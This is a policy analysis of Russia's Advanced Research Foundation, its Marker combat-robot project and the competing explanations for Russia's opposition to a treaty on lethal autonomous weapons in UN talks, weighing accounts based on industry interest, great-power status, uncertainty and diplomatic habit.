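FPI's leaders have talked about moving people away from the fighting since the foundation's early days. In 2013 a representative described a project to take soldiers out of the line of fire while giving them control of robots "fighting for" them, according to The Moscow Times' *Kurchatov Institute Developing Robot Soldiers* (2013). Two years later Sergei Garbuk, then deputy head, spoke of a "man-made operator" that could replace people in tasks requiring intelligence, such as picking out terrorists in a crowd, according to Russoft's *Russia hopes to create robots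 with artificial intelligence within 7-to-10 years* (2015). By April 2020 Davydov expected robots gradually to replace "living fighters" because they could act "faster, more accurately and more selectively", according to Atherton's *Robots Will Replace Soldiers In Combat, Says Russia* (2020).

None of these officials said that a machine should decide to fire. Davydov came closest, since acting "more selectively" suggests that the robot helps choose targets. FPI's 2019 forecast of "a gradual reduction in the role of the operator" is even vaguer and could refer mostly to driving and aiming.

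In Geneva that same year, Russia called human control "an important limiting factor". This is compatible with FPI's forecast because Russia's idea of control does not depend on an operator at the trigger. In its 2019 paper, Russia left the decision on whether and how to use LAWS to the person who plans the operation. It had gone further in its 2018 paper, writing that reserving target identification and the order to strike for humans was "hardly a promising approach" and that machines would do both better under certain conditions. An FPI robot that chose its own targets on a mission planned by an officer would be consistent with both papers.

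## How analysts explain the link

FPI appears to have had someone in the Russian delegation at least once, although none of the six Russian papers mentions it. The UN participant list for the GGE's 2019 sessions includes Aleksei Kononov of the "Prospective Studies Foundation" among the Russians. This name is a literal translation of FPI's Russian name, so it almost certainly means FPI, though Kononov's job there is unconfirmed.

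### A seat in the delegation

The list has 16 Russian names for the two sessions, held in March and August. Nine belong to the Foreign Ministry, two of them interpreters. The Defence Ministry and the Ministry for Industry and Trade each sent two people. The other three were Kononov and one delegate each from Southern Federal University and the Federal Service for Military-Technical Cooperation, which oversees arms exports. The diplomats therefore had people with them who knew what Russia was building and selling.

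Russia also proposed its narrow definition of LAWS in 2019. That July, FPI's head, Andrei Grigoryev, told TASS that two tracked Marker prototypes were undergoing tests. Kononov could have told the diplomats about Marker or commented on the definition, but there is no public record of any advice he gave or of which session he attended. The list covers only 2019, so it is unclear whether FPI was present in other years.

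Defence researchers often attend these meetings. In 2019, Sweden sent three people from its Defence Research Agency, and Switzerland sent a research director for unmanned systems. PIR Center counts both countries among those that favoured negotiating bans. An FPI expert's attendance is therefore compatible with almost any policy, and Kononov may have been there only to answer technical questions.

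The Defence Ministry is a stronger link. Russia's definition closely resembles the ministry's, and Russia repeated it in a 2023 GGE paper on its armed forces' plans for developing and using weapons with AI. In June 2020, Oleg Martyanov of FPI's robotics centre spoke of handing Marker's results to "the customer", which TASS identified as the ministry. Grigoryev told TASS in February 2021 that Marker was only a concept and that the ministry would develop the actual machines. Ministry officials had reason to care about both the robots and the definition, but no published document shows them connecting the two.

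Analysts have also paid little attention to FPI's seat. No study or commentary from 2025 or 2026 appears to name FPI as a reason for Russia's stance. Analysts who try to explain that stance write about Russian weapons development in general or about Russian foreign policy.

### Freedom to develop

The most common explanation is that Russia wants to avoid rules that could limit what it builds. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accused Russia of inconsistency in November 2017, after the GGE's first meeting. Russia had just announced that it would accept no ban, moratorium or regulation, partly because no working examples of the weapons existed. "It sure looks like Russian companies are racing to develop them," Scharre said in Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations*. Others at the meeting pointed out that the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov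 was already marketing weapons with autonomous targeting and firing.

The two positions are less contradictory than they sound. A company can race to develop something that doesn't exist yet, and arms makers exaggerate in their advertising. But Scharre also cited Russian commanders who had announced that they intended to develop such weapons. If they meant it, lack of interest in the weapons was not why Russia called a treaty premature.

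Markotkin and Chernenko wrote in 2020 that Russia's opposition came from lobbying for its defence industry, and that most countries producing unmanned vehicles behaved the same way. Boulanin and colleagues, also in 2020, saw Russia's vagueness about LAWS as a way to keep room for manoeuvre in deciding what counts as responsible use of military AI. The lobbying claim is more specific, so it needs more specific evidence, such as a company's letter to the Foreign Ministry. The closest public evidence is the 2019 delegation list, which shows that officials responsible for industry and arms exports had access to the diplomats.

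Russia itself asked in its 2024 submission that no definition of LAWS be "construed as limiting technological progress", although the same clause refers to research on "peaceful" robotics and AI. Peaceful and military work often share the same software, as Russia pointed out in 2017, so protecting peaceful research can easily protect military research too.

In a 2022 study of Russia's statements in the talks, Anna Nadibaidze raised a puzzle for this line of explanation. Russia was behind the United States and China in AI research, patents and funding, and it depended heavily on foreign hardware. A country in that position might be expected to welcome limits on the leaders, but Russia rejected them.

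Nadibaidze asks why Russia would oppose a treaty that could help it catch up in AI. Russia may doubt that its rivals would obey the treaty, since an inspector cannot easily tell whether a drone's software allows it to fire without permission. A ban might also have held Russia back in military robotics, where Nadibaidze describes its research as already advanced, while leaving its rivals ahead in AI as a whole. Russia's opposition is a problem for the idea that it is simply calculating who would win an arms race, but a government can be behind and still want to keep its options open.

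### Status and sovereignty

Nadibaidze argues that Russia's leaders see their country as a great power and judge proposed rules accordingly. She studied the CCW meetings up to March 2022, reading Russia's papers and listening to recordings of its diplomats. She grouped her findings under the themes of international rules, human control and technology. She interpreted the statements in light of Russia's broader foreign policy rather than searching for particular words such as "sovereignty".

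Two ideas recur in Nadibaidze's analysis: that the world should be multipolar, with several centres of power instead of US leadership, and that Russia must take part in global decisions as an equal of the other great powers. In 2017, for example, Russia accepted that "meaningful human control" might be a useful concept, but by 2019 its representative was warning that the phrase could serve "narrowly focused national interests". Russia also wanted the experts working on a definition to come from a fair spread of regions. In her reading, Russian diplomats feared that a small group of states would set terms that everyone else would have to accept.

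Russia's choice of forum fits this explanation. When the Russian Foreign Ministry objected to the New York talks in 2024, one of its arguments was that the GGE already included every key state working on the technology. PIR Center similarly distinguishes the few countries that develop highly automated weapons from the rest, whose views it calls largely theoretical. On this view, the countries with the weapons should count for more. But the GGE also gives Russia a veto, which it would want to keep regardless of how it saw its own status.

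Nadibaidze does not argue that identity caused the policy in any linear way, and she offers her account as an addition to explanations based on military interest. But her method makes the account hard to disprove, because a reader who already expects to find great-power identity will see it in almost any appeal to sovereignty.

Comparing Russia with other countries would be a better test of the identity explanation, and the little evidence available gives it weak support. Nadibaidze notes that the United States, Japan, China and Israel also warned against restricting useful technology. These governments have very different ideas of their place in the world but have used much the same arguments, so identity may explain how Russia talks about LAWS better than it explains why Russia opposes a treaty.

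### Uncertainty and habit

Samuel Bendett, the CNA analyst who later followed Marker, attributed less calculation to Russia when he spoke to Defense One in 2017. He said Russians were "unsure how exactly AI-driven military robotics systems would function" because the use of AI in battle was still an evolving idea. Their defensive position didn't surprise him either, since Russia stresses national sovereignty in many international forums. Yet Bendett had also documented Russia's interest in the technology, including a Defence Ministry plan for military robotics that ran from 2014 to 2025 and at least ten ministry research centres studying autonomy in warfare.

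In 2015, FPI's own managers also found it hard to point to any fully autonomous military system. In February 2021, Grigoryev told TASS that even second-generation combat robots were still at the concept stage, and that Marker would help test technology for the third, fourth and fifth generations. Russia's complaint that the GGE was discussing weapons nobody had built was convenient, but it may also have been sincere.

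Russia might oppose a ban because it does not yet know what its research will produce. The government set up FPI to fund research with unpredictable results, and giving up a class of weapons before seeing those results would make little sense. This reasoning would connect FPI to Russia's diplomacy even if nobody at the foundation had asked for protection. However, no Russian official is on record as having reasoned this way.

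Russia has also used similar language about weapons that don't involve AI. In 2014 the head of its CCW delegation, Vladimir Yermakov, dismissed humanitarian concerns about mines other than anti-personnel mines as "irrelevant and biased". Three years later he called the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter smaller bomblets, "a politicized document". He said its definition suited states trying to keep their own military advantages. Russia objects to "meaningful human control" in the same way, arguing that a humanitarian proposal is really political and that its definition favours other states.

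This is good evidence that FPI's robots alone do not explain the Russian position, because Yermakov's argument does not depend on them. It is weaker evidence that Russia objects out of habit. Mines and cluster munitions are useful to an army that expects to fight large land wars, so Russia may have been protecting its arsenal in those cases too. If Russian diplomats also objected to a ban on a weapon that Russia did not want, habit would be a more likely explanation than interest.

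### The view from Moscow

Russian analysts who defend the official position mostly treat it as a matter of law and good drafting. PIR Center argues that states should consider a new treaty only when there is clear evidence that a weapon can never be used lawfully. If LAWS don't yet exist, as Russia says, nobody can produce that evidence, and states would have to wait until the weapons exist to discuss banning them.

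PIR Center also describes Russia's view of the Martens Clause, an old rule that the "principles of humanity" still protect people where no treaty covers their case. Russia holds that the clause can be used to judge the people who program and use a weapon, but not the weapon itself. This is a reasonable point about responsibility, but it doesn't settle whether people may build a machine that will act where no one can judge the situation.

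RUSSTRAT's *Moscow is not on the side of killer robots*, a Russian commentary from December 2021, accuses supporters of a ban of wanting to outlaw every combat system that frightens them. It adds that Russia already requires human control over robots, under a national policy on regulating AI and robotics. That requirement does not settle the dispute in Geneva, which is over who decides what human control means.

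Vadim Kozyulin wrote in 2019 that Russia "cannot afford to save on military AI" because doing so could lead to a catastrophic loss later. This supports the idea that Russia wants freedom to develop it. That year he also described Russian officials as viewing arms control through an "anti-Russian prism", which is closer to Nadibaidze's account.

By October 2026 he was a senior researcher at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy. That month he defended the Russian and American changes to the September text, telling the news site Lenta.ru that the two countries had been trying to correct it by removing value judgements and bringing it into line with existing law. He said other experts had diluted it with human rights and ethical principles. Russia valued human dignity, he said, but he asked how anyone could turn that into specific treaty provisions.

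Kozyulin's argument covers only part of what the two delegations reportedly removed. A duty to take ethical considerations into account is indeed vague, but a requirement that a person review each target identified by AI before an attack is not a value judgement and is about as specific as such a rule can be. If the aim had been clearer drafting, that requirement should have been among the easiest passages to keep. Kozyulin also works for an institution of the ministry whose diplomats he was defending. His 2019 remarks are better evidence of motive because they were less flattering to the government.

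### Dates, drones and the American vote

These explanations differ on when Russia's position should have changed. If Russia was protecting a particular project, its opposition should have begun with the project and eased when the project lost importance. If Russia was acting out of uncertainty, that uncertainty should have lessened with experience. If the reason was status or habit, its position should have changed little.

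| Period | Russian military robotics | Russia in the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Defence Ministry begins its robotics plan; FPI opens its robotics centre | Wants discussion limited to fully autonomous systems |
| November 2017 | Work on Marker has not begun | Rejects any ban, moratorium or regulation |
| 2018–2019 | FPI starts Marker and tests two prototypes | Proposes its narrow definition; FPI apparently in the delegation |
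| 2022 | Marker project ends in January; full-scale war in Ukraine begins in February | Still opposes a treaty |
| 2023–2025 | The military reportedly loses interest in Marker | Votes against three General Assembly resolutions |
| 2026 | Marker still experimental | Resists "negotiate" but agrees to "elaborate" an instrument |

Russia's opposition began before the Marker project and continued after the army had reportedly rejected the robot, so Marker cannot explain it. The wider robotics programme fits the dates better, because the Defence Ministry's plan began in the same year as the talks. But the shared starting date is weak evidence of a link, especially since many armies were becoming interested in robots at the time.

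The war in Ukraine gave Russia more weapons to protect, but few of them came from FPI's test ranges. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, discusses small piloted drones, Lancet loitering munitions and long-range Shaheds. Russia's definition already excluded loitering munitions before the invasion, so Russia did not need to change it to protect them. In 2025 Russia rejected a longer list of terms, as one would expect of a government whose army had come to depend on these weapons, but it may equally have been responding to the drafts in Geneva.

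Bendett's point about uncertainty is less convincing today. It was plausible in 2017, when Russia had little experience of AI in combat. By 2025 Russia was describing itself as a major developer of AI-enabled weapons, yet its position had not softened. Russian officials may still be unsure about fully autonomous weapons, since their ground robots depend on remote control, but they are unlikely to be as unsure about military AI in general as they were in 2017.

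American policy is the strongest evidence against the view that weapons programmes decide a country's vote. The United States had substantial military AI programmes to protect both when it supported the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on LAWS and when it opposed the next one. An interest in developing weapons can make a government wary of a treaty, but the American reversal suggests that its political leaders still have considerable choice about how to act on that interest.

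The reversal also tests the argument of Nadibaidze, who wrote in 2022 that Russia was becoming more isolated and was unlikely to change its mind. She was right that Russia would keep resisting a treaty, but it became less isolated when Washington joined it. If Russia's main worry had been rules written by the United States and its allies, American opposition to those rules should have made the talks look less threatening. Russia instead kept objecting alongside the Americans. One could say that shaping the text with Washington gave Russia the equal standing it wanted, but then the theory would explain Russia's behavior whether the United States was its opponent or its partner.
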